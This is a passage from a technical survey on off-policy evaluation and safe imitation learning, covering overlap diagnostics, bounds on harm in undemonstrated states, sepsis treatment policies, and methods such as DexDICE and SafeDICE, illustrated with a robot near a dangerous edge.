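where e(x) is the propensity. Strict overlap with bound η holds if O* is at least η. Lei and colleagues describe n × O* as an effective sample size that makes no assumption about outcomes, and their assessment requires only independent draws from the same population.

In the equal pool of demonstration and learned-policy steps used for trimming, e at the edge is 20/21, so the robot's slack is about 0.048. A pool of 1,000 steps then has an effective size of 48, which is far more cautious than the usual ESS. But developers have to estimate the slack, and one way is to train a classifier to separate the two sources. D'Amour and colleagues showed that strict overlap limits how accurate any such classifier can be, so 90% accuracy would prove that the slack is at most 0.1. For the robot, even the best possible classifier is right only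 52% of the time because most steps look alike, so overall accuracy shows only that the slack is at most 0.48.

Testing a region the developers name in advance is more informative. Suppose a pool of 500 steps from each source contains ten edge steps from the learned policy and none from the demonstrator. At 95% confidence, the learned policy accounts for at least 74% of edge steps in the pool, so the slack is at most 0.26. The test requires steps from the learned policy, which someone has to collect by running the robot or a simulator. It also can't distinguish an edge the demonstrator rarely visits from one the demonstrator never visits, since either could produce a count of zero.

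*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) proposes a test whose null hypothesis is that overlap is seriously limited. Rejecting it reassures the analyst that standard estimators will behave well. The test needs only a few of the most extreme propensities, but these must be in the data, and a demonstration log that misses the region of poor overlap contains only ordinary ones.

Summary measures of overlap are no more sensitive to the edge. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes one such measure, the overlap coefficient, 1 − TV. Like TV, it changes by only a thousandth when the robot's demonstrations no longer include the edge. The survey lists testable diagnostics among the field's open problems.

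### The mean weight

Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves ESS, Q and the tail index unchanged. Analysts value this because they often don't know the correct scale, but the scale is what reveals missing support. The average of w over the demonstrations is

Σ d_D w = Σ d_L, summed over the places the demonstrator visits.

If the demonstrations cover everything the learned policy does, this equals 1. Otherwise, it equals 1 minus the share of time the learned policy spends outside their support. This relationship made it possible to estimate harm from the share of safe steps. When the demonstrator never visits the edge, the robot's shortfall from 1 is 0.02, or about four standard errors at 500 steps.

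The readings for the robot, with exact weights, are:

| Check | Log without edge steps | Log with one edge step |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | 99% | 59% |
| Largest weight's share, Q | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| Edge steps counted | 0 | 1 |
| Mean weight, with standard error | 0.981 ± 0.005 | 1.02 ± 0.04 |

The mean weight indicates a problem in the left-hand column, even though ESS and Q look excellent. In the right-hand column, the mean weight looks normal, while ESS and Q show that one step dominates. Checking the mean weight would also reveal the problem in the counterexample from Chatterjee and Diaconis, where the mean is 0.5.

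A shortfall in the mean weight doesn't show whether the support is missing or the region is absent from the log by chance, nor whether the missing behaviour is harmful. The shortfall also has to exceed the noise, so at 500 steps a region where the robot spends less than 1% of its time would probably go unnoticed. The main limitation is that the weights must have the right scale. Self-normalisation removes the shortfall completely by setting the mean to exactly 1, and so does a classifier whose weights are 2% too high on safe ground.

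### Sepsis treatment

Researchers have tried to learn better treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of intensive care patients. The best-known attempt, the AI Clinician of Komorowski and colleagues (2018), used estimated long-term value to rank combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers can't try such a policy on patients just to see what happens, so they evaluate it on reweighted records.

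*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies on the records of 500 patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 dose combinations. Because the set of choices was fixed, the researchers could calculate exactly the probability a language model gave each one. They multiplied the action ratios over each patient's stay, limiting each ratio to between 1/20 and 20. Policy values range from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better survival.

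| Policy | ESS out of 500 | Ratios capped | Largest patient's share of the weight | Estimated value, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned language model | 2.1 | 89% | 63% | 0.18 (−0.28 to 1.01) |
| Tuned language model, with doses selected by estimated value | 1.9 | 47% | 67% | 0.88 (0.76 to 0.97) |
| Policy in the style of the AI Clinician | 1.0 | 18% | almost 100% | −0.52 (−0.70 to 1.11) |
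| Small network imitating clinicians | 2.5 | 0.2% | at least 41% | −0.48 (−0.82 to 0.90) |

Under the untuned model, 89% of the logged doses were either more than 20 times or less than one-twentieth as likely as under the estimated clinician policy. The cap therefore determined most of the weights, rather than the policy's own behaviour. A low ESS with this much capping is a serious warning. The usual objection about rare outcomes is weaker here because survival is recorded for every patient.

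The imitation network is the most relevant case for distribution matching. It learned from clinicians' choices and almost never reached the cap, but its small departures from those choices multiplied over roughly ten decisions per patient, until one patient carried at least 41% of the weight. The researchers also sampled from the network at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its most likely choices even more likely and probably widened the gap between the network and the clinicians. Pei and colleagues cite a similar result from Lee and colleagues (2024), whose evaluation had an ESS of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

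The tuned model's interval is about a sixth as wide as the untuned model's, even though its ESS is slightly lower. Its value is also higher than the clinicians' estimated 0.67. A doubly robust estimate can have such a narrow interval if the few patients with large weights have small prediction errors. But the intervals hold the fitted models fixed, so they leave out the error from extrapolating to doses that clinicians seldom gave. The tuned model also did better in a second estimate, but that estimate used the same predictions, so the agreement is weaker evidence.

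At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the estimated clinician policy until the ESS was at least 10% of the number of validation patients and no patient had more than 10% of the weight. The limits differed slightly for small validation groups. The resulting estimates were more stable, but they were for the blended policy, which stays closer to existing practice. The language model's advantage over clinicians fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

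### Do confidence intervals avoid the problem?

Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that evaluations should report confidence intervals instead of ESS. The same weights, and so the same ESS, can produce very different errors depending on how much rewards vary. ESS also does not describe the error of methods that rely on a fitted model of outcomes, whereas interval width applies to any estimator. They also recommend running simulations where the true value is known, to check how often a method's intervals contain it. The two language-model policies support their argument, because they have nearly equal ESS values but clearly different intervals.

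Like ESS, interval width does not reveal a danger that is missing from the log. When the robot's log contains no edge steps, the interval has zero width and looks perfectly precise. A simulation would reveal the 39% coverage only if the developers included the edge in it. If they don't know about the edge, the simulated coverage will look fine too.

Some intervals do allow for unseen events. For 500 steps without an edge visit, a cap of 20 on the weight limits the learned policy's edge rate to 0.12 at 95% confidence, compared with about 0.056 for the interval based on safe steps. The interval based on the cap requires a known cap, and the one based on safe steps requires exact weights away from the edge. Developers must get this information from outside the log. If the demonstrator never visits the edge, there is no largest weight, so only the interval based on safe steps still gives a limit.

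## What can be concluded about states that no demonstration covers?

Demonstrations that never reach the edge can't show how much harm the robot does there, but they still put an upper limit on its total harm. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions confine a quantity to a range, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range to a single number.

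### A range instead of a number

Suppose that the demonstrator never goes to the edge and nobody knows how harmful a step there is. Let h be the expected harm of a step, between 0 and 1. The learned policy's total harm is

Σ d_L h = Σ d_D w h + d_L(edge) × h(edge),

where the sum on the right covers only the places the demonstrator visits. The demonstrations determine that sum. The last term could be anything from 0 to 0.02. If a step in the passage has an expected harm of 0.01 and the open path is harmless, total harm lies between 0.0013 and 0.0213. As in the Bing study, the width is the learned policy's share of time outside the support multiplied by the worst possible harm. If harm has no known maximum, the range has no upper end.

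Developers who can tolerate a harm of 0.03 could accept this policy without knowing anything about the edge. If they can tolerate only 0.01, they can't tell from the demonstrations whether the policy is acceptable.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, derive a range of this kind for the average effect of a treatment. They pick a cutoff c and assume the worst wherever a propensity is at or below c, or at or above 1 − c. The width of the range is the share of people with such propensities. Unlike trimming, which changes the question by dropping these people, this method keeps them and reports the uncertainty they cause. It can also treat thin overlap as missing support. A higher cutoff widens the range but makes its ends easier to estimate. When small propensities are so common that the usual estimate has infinite variance, Susmann and colleagues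 can still estimate a slightly wider, smoothed version of the range at the ordinary rate.

### After the first step outside the data

The width of 0.02 assumes that developers know how much time the robot spends at the edge. Demonstrations that never reach the edge don't show whether a robot there returns to the path, stays or breaks. Once the robot leaves the support, the demonstrations determine nothing about the rest of the run, including how long the robot stays outside.

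Let τ be the number of steps before that first departure. In discounted time, all the steps from then on have a combined share of

(1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^τ.

Each of those steps could cause anywhere from no harm to the maximum harm, so the range for total harm has a width of E[γ^τ], where a run that never leaves counts as zero. Suppose a robot still inside the demonstrated region moves to the edge with probability 0.02 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the width is 0.02/(1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.67. To reduce the width back to 0.02, developers would need to know, from a simulator or another source, how soon the robot returns and that it still works when it does.

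A cruder analysis can give a limit on the loss that is larger than any possible loss. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) criticizes an earlier guarantee for this. That guarantee allowed a loss of up to V_max × ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the probability of insufficient coverage and V_max is the largest possible value of a run. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, V_max is 100, so an ε of 0.02 gives a limit of 200, twice V_max.

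If one step is unsupported, the weight for whole runs no longer exists everywhere, but the two distributions over runs can still overlap. The robot in this example stays inside the support for 20 steps in 67% of runs, and the demonstrations still describe those runs. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that one unsupported step makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that they share no runs. They also note that multiplying one-step ranges does not give a valid range for a trajectory, and they list finding the tightest possible ranges, under assumptions such as smoothness, as an open problem.

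### Estimating the chance of leaving

Although the demonstrations say nothing about what happens outside, they can show how often the learned policy gets there. The environment is the same for both policies. If both start from the same states, the learned policy can leave the support only by choosing an action that the demonstrator never chooses in that state. Let W be the product of the action ratios π_L/π_D over a demonstrated run of T steps. Its average is

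E_D[W] = Σ P_D(run) × P_L(run)/P_D(run) = Σ P_L(run),

summed over the runs that the demonstrator could produce. This is the probability that the learned policy stays inside the support for all T steps, so

P(leaves within T steps) = 1 − E_D[W].

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove the one-step version in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, and the mean-weight check is also based on it. For the robot's 20-step runs, this is the same calculation as subtracting the share of safe runs from one, which was accurate with 500 demonstration runs.

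The estimate is much less accurate when leaving the support is rare and the two policies also differ inside it. Suppose that the mean squared action ratio is 1.05 at each step and that the policy leaves with probability 0.0001 per step. If the steps are independent, it leaves in about 1% of 100-step runs. The mean of W² is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, so an estimate from 500 runs has a standard deviation of 0.51. Reducing that to 0.005, half the true probability, would take about 5 million runs. The average weight in a sample is usually too low, so the estimate tends to overstate the probability of leaving. Occasionally, a run with a very large weight can raise the average above 1 and make the estimated probability negative.

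Developers can reduce the noise if they can list the actions the demonstrator never takes in each state. Let u(s) be the total probability that the learned policy gives to those actions in state s. Then

P(first leaves at step t) = E_D[W_t u(s_t)],

where W_t multiplies the action ratios of the steps before t. Adding these probabilities over the run gives the chance of leaving. If u is 0.0001 in every state, the standard deviation in the last example falls from 0.51 to less than 0.002. Most of this gain disappears if the policy leaves only from states the demonstrator rarely visits, such as the last stretch before the edge.

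Both formulas need exact action probabilities. Rare actions also increase the amount of data the estimate needs. Under the one-step guarantee of Sachdeva and colleagues, estimating the share of unsupported actions to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 184 million decisions in the worst case if the rarest logged action has a probability of 0.01.

### Assuming that harm changes gradually

To narrow the range itself, developers need assumptions about places without data. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the expected outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance. An uncovered place x then has an expected harm of at most

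the smallest value of h(x′) + L × distance(x, x′) over all covered places x′,

and a matching formula gives the lower limit. If the robot's edge is 10 cm from the nearest demonstrated place, where harm is zero, and L is 0.02 per centimetre, a step at the edge has an expected harm of at most 0.2. With the robot's share of time there known to be 0.02, the range for total harm shrinks from 0.02 to 0.004. If L is 0.1 per centimetre or more, the assumption doesn't help at all.

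Khan and colleagues tested the method on records of which news articles Yahoo showed visitors and whether they clicked. They kept only the visits that fitted a restrictive policy, then evaluated less restrictive ones. When 16.8% of visits lacked overlap, the ranges with L = 1 were 73.5% narrower than ranges based only on the fact that clicks are 0 or 1. When 4.3% lacked overlap, they were 91.5% narrower. A model of clicks used without a range overestimated the value of the new policies.

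The ends of the range can be hard to estimate. With n data points and d measured characteristics, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about n^(−1/(d+2)). With five characteristics, reducing the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes about 10 million times as much data. In high-dimensional data such as camera images, most points are also far from their nearest neighbours, which makes the range wide.

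A value of L that is too small can look acceptable until the sample is large. In a test based on yeast data, the fitted outcomes stayed within a slope of 2 in 99.5% of samples of 5,000 observations, but in only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. This check covers only places with data, and Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may be much less smooth elsewhere.

### Is smoothness believable next to a cliff?

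At a cliff, harm jumps from 0 to 1, and no finite Lipschitz constant L allows a jump. If every demonstrated step was harmless, the steepest slope in the data is zero, and an analyst who used that slope as L would conclude that the edge is harmless too. Collisions cause the same problem, since a gripper 1 mm from a glass does no damage but may break the glass if it moves any closer.

Random variation in the robot's movements makes expected harm rise more gradually as the robot aims closer to the drop. Suppose the robot aims to stop at a given distance from the drop, and its stopping point has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Its expected harm rises by at most 0.08 per centimetre. Smoothness is now a defensible assumption but a weak one, because a robot that is safe when it aims for one point could still have an expected harm as high as 0.8 when it aims 10 cm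 closer. Expected harm rises more steeply if the robot is more precise. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the slope can reach 0.4 per centimetre, and a safe demonstration puts no limit on the expected harm of aiming more than 2.5 cm closer to the drop.

Khan and colleagues also consider the assumption that outcomes change in only one direction. Harm probably doesn't decrease as the robot approaches the edge, but this gives only a lower limit on harm beyond the last demonstrated place. A safety check needs the upper limit, which remains 1.

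Developers can ask how steeply harm would have to rise to change their decision, rather than defend one value of L. Ma and colleagues propose this form of sensitivity analysis. They use an ordinary confidence interval where overlap is good and a worst-case interval elsewhere, then raise L until the conclusion changes. If the robot's developers can tolerate a total harm of 0.005, the policy becomes unacceptable only if the expected harm of a step at the edge is above 0.25. Over 10 cm, that is a slope of 0.025 per centimetre. Near a drop, harm can easily rise faster than that for a robot with a 5 cm stopping error, so the developers shouldn't accept the policy on this evidence.

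Ma and colleagues judge whether a slope is plausible by comparing it with slopes in the region of good overlap. They tested this on data from a randomised trial of bonuses for unemployed people who found work, resampled to create poor overlap. As overlap worsened, intervals from trimmed data missed the true effect more often. The worst-case interval contained the effect in the poorly covered group when L was set at the 80th percentile of the observed slopes. In a separate simulation, coverage was reliable with L at the 95th percentile. For the robot, every percentile of the observed slopes would be zero, so knowledge of the cliff has to come from outside the demonstrations.

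### Restrict actions, extrapolate rewards or restrict policies

Developers can also change the policy so that less of its behaviour is unknown. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to do this when a system makes one decision at a time and some actions never appear in its log. Ordinary reweighting gives those actions a reward of zero, so training can favour them if real rewards are negative. In their example, one available policy has a true reward of −0.1 and another has −0.7. If the worse policy gives 60% or more of its probability to unlogged actions, training may choose it even with unlimited data.

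Restricting actions sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest. The robot can leave the support only through an unsupported action, so this would keep it inside for the whole run if the developers knew exactly which actions the demonstrator could take. But a finite log contains only the actions the demonstrator took. The system also has to query the old policy at every decision.

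Rewards can be extrapolated to states and actions that no demonstration covers. A conservative method assumes the lowest possible reward, which discourages unsupported actions without forbidding them. Another method estimates the rewards with a regression model, but nobody can check the model's errors outside the data.

Restricting policies keeps the total probability of unsupported actions at or below κ. Training enforces this limit by holding the average weight close enough to 1, and does not require a reward model.

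Sachdeva and colleagues tested these methods on image classification and credit card data after removing some actions from the logs. Restricting policies did well on both, as did a doubly robust method, which extrapolates rewards with a regression model. When the researchers withheld features from the regression model, the methods that relied on it did much worse, while restricting policies was unaffected. Restricting actions did poorly, probably because it excluded many of the best choices. The researchers recommend restricting policies.

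That recommendation is about average reward. When an unsupported action could be catastrophic, avoiding such actions may be worthwhile even if it excludes some good ones. The risk allowed at each decision also accumulates over time, so with κ = 0.001, a policy could leave the support in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

### Borrowing support from an earlier moment

An action may have no support in the current situation but have support given an earlier one. For example, doctors might never give a drug to patients whose blood pressure is normal now. But patients who looked alike an hour ago may have diverged since, so some received the drug and others didn't. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) calculates its weights from the probability of each action given the earlier situation, and adds a model of rewards that also uses the current situation.

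DOLCE requires overlap at the earlier moment and a logging policy that depends only on the current situation. It also requires the reward model's error to be the same in every current situation that shares the same earlier situation and action, a condition Tamano calls residual invariance. In simulations designed to satisfy these conditions, DOLCE remained nearly unbiased as support violations increased, while the errors of standard methods rose sharply.

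On records from 16,043 intensive care stays, DOLCE and three standard methods all estimated that 95% of patients would reach a blood pressure target under a new policy. The target was easy to reach and nobody knows the policy's true value, so this test can't show whether DOLCE improved the estimate.

Residual invariance fails for the robot at the edge. A model trained only on harmless steps predicts zero harm everywhere, so its error is zero on the path and large at the edge. The errors differ even if two robots, one on the path and one at the edge, were in the same place a second earlier and now take the same action.

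### When nothing has happened yet

A log without edge visits does limit how often the demonstrator goes there. If each independent step reaches the edge with probability p, the chance of no visit in n steps is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the log at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", so named because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For 500 steps, the limit is 0.006.

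The limit is for the demonstrator alone. Without a cap on the weight, it doesn't carry over to the learned policy.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 500 steps come from ten runs and the hazard, such as a wet floor, is either present or absent for a whole run. The developers then have only ten trials, and the hazard could be present in up to 26% of runs. The rule applies only to a hazard they specified in advance, so it doesn't limit the combined probability of all the dangers they failed to think of.

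### How much data could fill the gaps?

Recording more of the same behaviour may not be a practical way to cover the missing states. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) study developers who must choose a fixed policy for collecting data before they know how the environment works. With A actions, S states and runs of H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best can take a number of runs of order

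A^min(S − 1, H)/ε².

The proof uses a problem like a combination lock, where only the right sequence of actions leads to the reward. With two actions, 20 steps and more than 20 states, the first factor is about a million. Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best fixed strategy in the worst case. Starting from a nearly optimal policy doesn't remove the exponential growth. If developers can adapt their experiments as they learn, the required data grow only polynomially, but experimenting near a hazard may be too dangerous.

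A good representation of the states doesn't remove the problem either. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a lower bound of order (d/2)^H samples that holds even when the data cover the features well. Here d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and H is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, the bound is on the order of 10 billion samples. Xiao and colleagues point out that the problems behind such results would need only polynomial amounts of data if the log covered every state-action pair evenly, so the difficulty is getting that coverage.

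These are worst cases, and the first bound stays manageable if either the number of states or the horizon is small. They mostly concern finding the best policy, which imitation doesn't attempt, but Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier observation that evaluating a given policy can also take exponentially many runs. Suppose a hazard appears only after a particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, and the learned policy makes those choices. A log of random choices would contain the hazard about once in a million runs, and a log from a demonstrator who always avoids one of those choices would never contain it.

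## Can training keep a policy inside the demonstrated region?

The less time a policy spends outside the demonstrations, the less developers have to assume about what happens there. Training can discourage departures by penalising the policy for differing from a set of safe demonstrations, or by forbidding state-action pairs that the safe demonstrator never visited. The penalty also pushes the policy to visit each pair about as often as the demonstrator did, while the ban only restricts which pairs it may visit.

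### How often, or only where

Suppose the robot's developers have recordings from a careful demonstrator, d_S, and from a fast operator, d_P, who saves time by using the narrow passage but also strays to the edge. A penalty method minimises KL(d_L ‖ d_P) + α KL(d_L ‖ d_S). A support constraint minimises KL(d_L ‖ d_P) alone, but only over policies that stay inside the support of d_S. With α = 1, and ignoring the requirement that the frequencies come from a single policy, the solutions are:

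| Region | Careful demonstrator, d_S | Fast operator, d_P | Penalty | Support constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Narrow passage | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Dangerous edge | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods keep the robot off the edge, because KL(d_L ‖ d_S) is infinite for any policy that goes where the careful demonstrator never does. But the penalty also makes the robot use the passage about half as often, only because the careful demonstrator seldom used it.

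The comparison reverses if the careful demonstrator is at the edge for one step in a thousand. The edge is then inside the support. An exact support constraint ignores how often the demonstrator visits each place, so it lets the policy copy the fast operator and spend 10% of its time at the edge. The penalty limits that share to about 1.3%. The safety of a support constraint therefore depends entirely on which places count as safe.

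### How DexDICE works

*DexDICE* applies a support constraint without trial runs or cost labels. Developers supply safe demonstrations, which may be slow, and high-performing demonstrations, which may be dangerous. They add a larger unlabelled log, d_U, which includes both sets and shows how the environment responds to actions. The problem is to

minimise KL(d_L ‖ d_P), subject to Σ d_L(s, a) = 1, summed over the support of d_S,

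together with the usual flow constraint. A multiplier λ enforces the support constraint, and a function ν(s) enforces the flow constraint. The solution is

d_L/d_U = exp(A − 1), where A = log(d_P/d_U) + λ 1_S + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

This ratio compares the policy with the unlabelled log, so it differs from the weight w. 1_S equals 1 inside the safe support and 0 outside. Training fits λ and ν, then clones the logged actions, counting each in proportion to its ratio. With a finite λ, the formula makes pairs outside the safe support less likely but not impossible. In the paper's robot experiment, λ started at 5. At that value, a pair outside the safe support counts about 1/148 as much as an otherwise identical pair inside it.

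Nobody knows the support of d_S exactly, so a classifier estimates the ratio d_S/d_U by comparing the safe demonstrations with the unlabelled log. A pair counts as safe if its estimated ratio reaches a threshold, which developers set so that less than a fraction κ of the safe demonstrations fall below it.

The careless operators in the log spent 10% of their time at the edge, and the demonstrator spent one step in a thousand there. The ratio of the demonstrator's share of time to the operators' was 1.50 on the open path, 0.33 in the passage and 0.01 at the edge. With κ = 0.01, the value in the paper's main experiments, the threshold is 0.33, which excludes the edge even though the demonstrator visited it. With κ = 0.001 the edge counts as safe, and with κ = 0.2 the passage is excluded too. The method can exclude the edge only because the careless operators went there so often. If they had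 visited it as rarely as the demonstrator, its ratio would be 1 and it would count as safe.

### The theorem of zero unsafe visits

The theorem treats a pair as unsafe if it occurs in the unlabelled data but lies outside the support of d_S. It uses the classifier's ideal output, d_S/(d_S + d_U), which is zero on all such pairs. If the careful demonstrator never visits the edge, this ideal score is 0.60 on the open path, 0.25 in the passage and 0 at the edge. Suppose the trained classifier's score is always within 0.12 of the ideal. The edge then scores at most 0.12 and the passage at least 0.13, so a threshold between them excludes the edge, and a moderate error of this size causes no unsafe visits.

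In general, a policy that stays inside the estimated support spends zero time in the unsafe region, with probability at least 1 − δ, if:

- the support of the safe demonstrations contains no pair that is unsafe in the environment;
- the n safe steps that set the threshold are independent draws from d_S;
- the classifier's error is at most ε at every state-action pair, with probability at least 1 − δ/2;
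- the policy goes only where the unlabelled data go, and d_L/d_U has an upper limit;
- safe pairs, apart from rarely visited ones, have ideal scores of at least μ, where μ is more than 2ε;
- κ is greater than κ₀ + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where κ₀ is the share of the safe demonstrator's steps with ideal scores of μ or less.

The third condition is the most demanding. Training lowers the classifier's average error, but the theorem requires a limit on its worst error, including in regions with very few recorded steps. *DexDICE* reports the probability that the classifier scores a random safe pair above a random unsafe one, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across 11 benchmark tasks. A threshold that kept 99% of safe pairs and admitted no unsafe ones would imply a probability of at least 0.99, so the theorem's conditions probably didn't hold on those tasks.

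With κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the last condition also requires more than 18,400 independent safe steps, even if κ₀ is zero. The main experiments used ten safe runs per task, and neighbouring steps in a run are far from independent. The researchers acknowledge that their diagnostics monitor the theorem's conditions but do not certify that they hold.

### The trained policy can act anywhere

Even if every condition holds, the theorem covers only an ideal policy that never leaves the estimated support. The trained policy draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which gives some probability to every range of actions. *DexDICE* acknowledges this gap and measures it. On six tasks, an average of 14.88% of the policy's steps fell outside the estimated support.

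Adding a filter that adjusts each proposed action until its safety score reaches the threshold cut the share to 0.88%. Average return fell from 0.650 to 0.623, and average cost fell from 45% to 36% of the limit. If the remaining departures were independent, 59% of 100-step runs would still contain at least one. The filter can fail if its search ends too soon or if the robot has reached a state where no action is inside the estimated support.

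### Thirty-eight simulated tasks and one robot

DexDICE was tested on 38 simulated tasks in navigation, locomotion and driving, with ten safe and ten high-performing runs for each. It met the cost limit on 31 tasks. On 19 tasks, counting near-ties, it had the highest return of any method that met the limit. The comparison included DemoDICE-S, which replaces the support constraint with a penalty for diverging from the safe data.

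| Task group | Tasks | DexDICE: limit met | DexDICE: average return | DemoDICE-S: limit met | DemoDICE-S: average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 21 | 17 | 0.37 | 18 | 0.27 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 7 | 0.59 | 5 | 0.46 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 7 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.33 |

DemoDICE-S met the limit on 32 tasks, one more than DexDICE, but had lower returns in every group, so the support constraint's clear advantage was in returns. Meeting the limit means an average cost of at most 20, 40 or 80 per run, depending on the task, which is a much weaker result than the theorem's zero visits.

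DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations, too few to estimate the support reliably. It also failed when the two experts' behavior barely overlapped, for example when only 5% of the high-performing runs were safe. With no overlap, KL(d_L ‖ d_P) is infinite for every permitted policy, so the objective doesn't distinguish between these policies.

For a physical test, one operator drove a wheeled robot past two obstacles 114 times, including ten deliberately cautious runs and ten aggressive ones. The researchers counted a violation whenever the robot came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle. Each trained policy then made ten trips:

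| Method | Reached the goal | Average time, successful trips | Time steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| DemoDICE-U, a penalty for diverging from the cautious runs | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

Cloning only the cautious runs still led to violations, possibly because small errors carried the robot away from the demonstrated states. DexDICE had the best record, with no violations in ten trips, but its true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. All ten trips took place in the same arena.

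### Learning from examples of what to avoid

Developers may find it easier to label dangerous runs than safe ones, since crashes and user complaints identify themselves. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), need a few labelled unsafe runs, d_N, and a large unlabelled log that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. If a share α of the log is unsafe, subtracting it leaves the safe distribution:

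(d_U − α d_N)/(1 − α).

Because α is unknown, the method estimates it as the smallest value of d_U/d_N, which is the largest multiple of d_N it can subtract from d_U without making any frequency negative. Suppose half of the log comes from the demonstrator, who visits the edge one step in a thousand, and half from a reckless operator who spends 20% of the time there. The ratio is smallest at the edge, where it gives an estimate of 50.25% instead of the true 50%, and subtracting that much removes the edge from the target entirely.

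Jang and colleagues prove that the estimated target is close to the true safe distribution in total variation if some pair is common in unsafe runs and very rare in safe ones. Their result bounds the error in the target, whereas DexDICE's theorem concerns how often an ideal policy enters the unsafe region. A policy that imitates the target imperfectly can still enter that region.

The subtraction also can't remove a hazard that the labelled runs don't show. In the DexDICE tests, SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of the 38 tasks. The researchers attribute this to unsafe demonstrations that covered too little of the unsafe region. The methods received different kinds of data, so the tests compared the algorithms and their data together. SafeDICE also assumes that the log mixes two kinds of behaviour, while *OSIL* (2026) allows for runs with a range of costs.

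### Rewarding familiar behaviour

Random expert distillation needs only expert demonstrations and an environment to practise in. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, start with a neural network whose parameters are random and fixed. They train a second network to predict the first one's output on the expert's state-action pairs. Its predictions should be accurate near the demonstrations and worse elsewhere, so the reward is

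r(s, a) = exp(−σ × squared prediction error),

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. Unlike the reward in adversarial imitation, this one stays fixed while the policy learns, and training needs no density ratio.

The method's guarantees are weaker than those of the kernel-based support estimator that inspired it. A state-action pair outside the support can have a small prediction error by coincidence, and averaging over several random networks reduces this risk but does not generally remove it. If the expert acts so randomly that every pair has some probability, a perfect support estimate gives every pair the same reward. The reward also never falls below zero, so a policy that permanently leaves the demonstrated region loses only the reward it would have earned by staying.

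Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated road with obstacles, using one human demonstration and an added penalty for ending a run in an unfamiliar state. The reward was close to zero in collisions and near-collisions, although nobody had labelled them as dangerous. The policy still did not reliably avoid collisions. Over five runs, it travelled an average of 4,825 units of the 7,485-unit track before a collision, compared with 1,033 for behavioural cloning.

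*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that performance suffers when expert data are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that the method can have trouble when the initial policy is far from the expert, because the reward then provides little guidance.

### Wasserstein matching

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart states are. It stays finite when the distributions don't overlap, as long as the states are a finite distance apart.

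Suppose the demonstrator never visits the edge. The edge is 10 cm from the passage, and the passage is 100 cm from the open path. To match the demonstrator's frequencies, we must move 0.02 of the learned policy's probability from the edge to the passage, and then 0.05 from the passage to the path. Multiplying each probability by the distance it moves gives a total of 0.02 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.2 cm. The edge contributes only 4% of this total because a fatal step can be physically very close to a safe one.

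This distance W does give a guarantee. If the demonstrator never comes closer than r to the unsafe region, all the probability inside that region has to move at least r, so

d_L(A) ≤ W/r.

The limit for the robot is 52%, while the true share is 2%. To certify a share of at most 0.1%, developers would need W, averaged over everything the robot does, to be at most a tenth of a millimetre. They could instead choose a distance that puts the edge far from the passage, but they would need to know where the danger is to do so.

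Qu and colleagues describe PW-DICE, an offline method that uses Wasserstein geometry to relax the support requirement, but they argue that it still relies on density ratios. *DexDICE* also points out that if two experts have nothing in common, the best permitted policy would still do nothing that the high-performing expert did, even when the Wasserstein distance is finite.

### Recovery demonstrations

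Recovery demonstrations carry no general guarantee, but they can supply the supported action that the action filter lacks in a state where the robot has already gone wrong.

The added recordings also work better with a support constraint than with frequency matching, which would copy the extra time they show near the edge. A support constraint lets the robot turn back from the edge without requiring it to do so often.

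Developers have to label these recordings carefully, because stepping back from the edge is safe but the steps that brought the robot there may not be. If they put the whole run in the safe set, the constraint permits the approach as well as the recovery.

### Does demonstrated mean safe?

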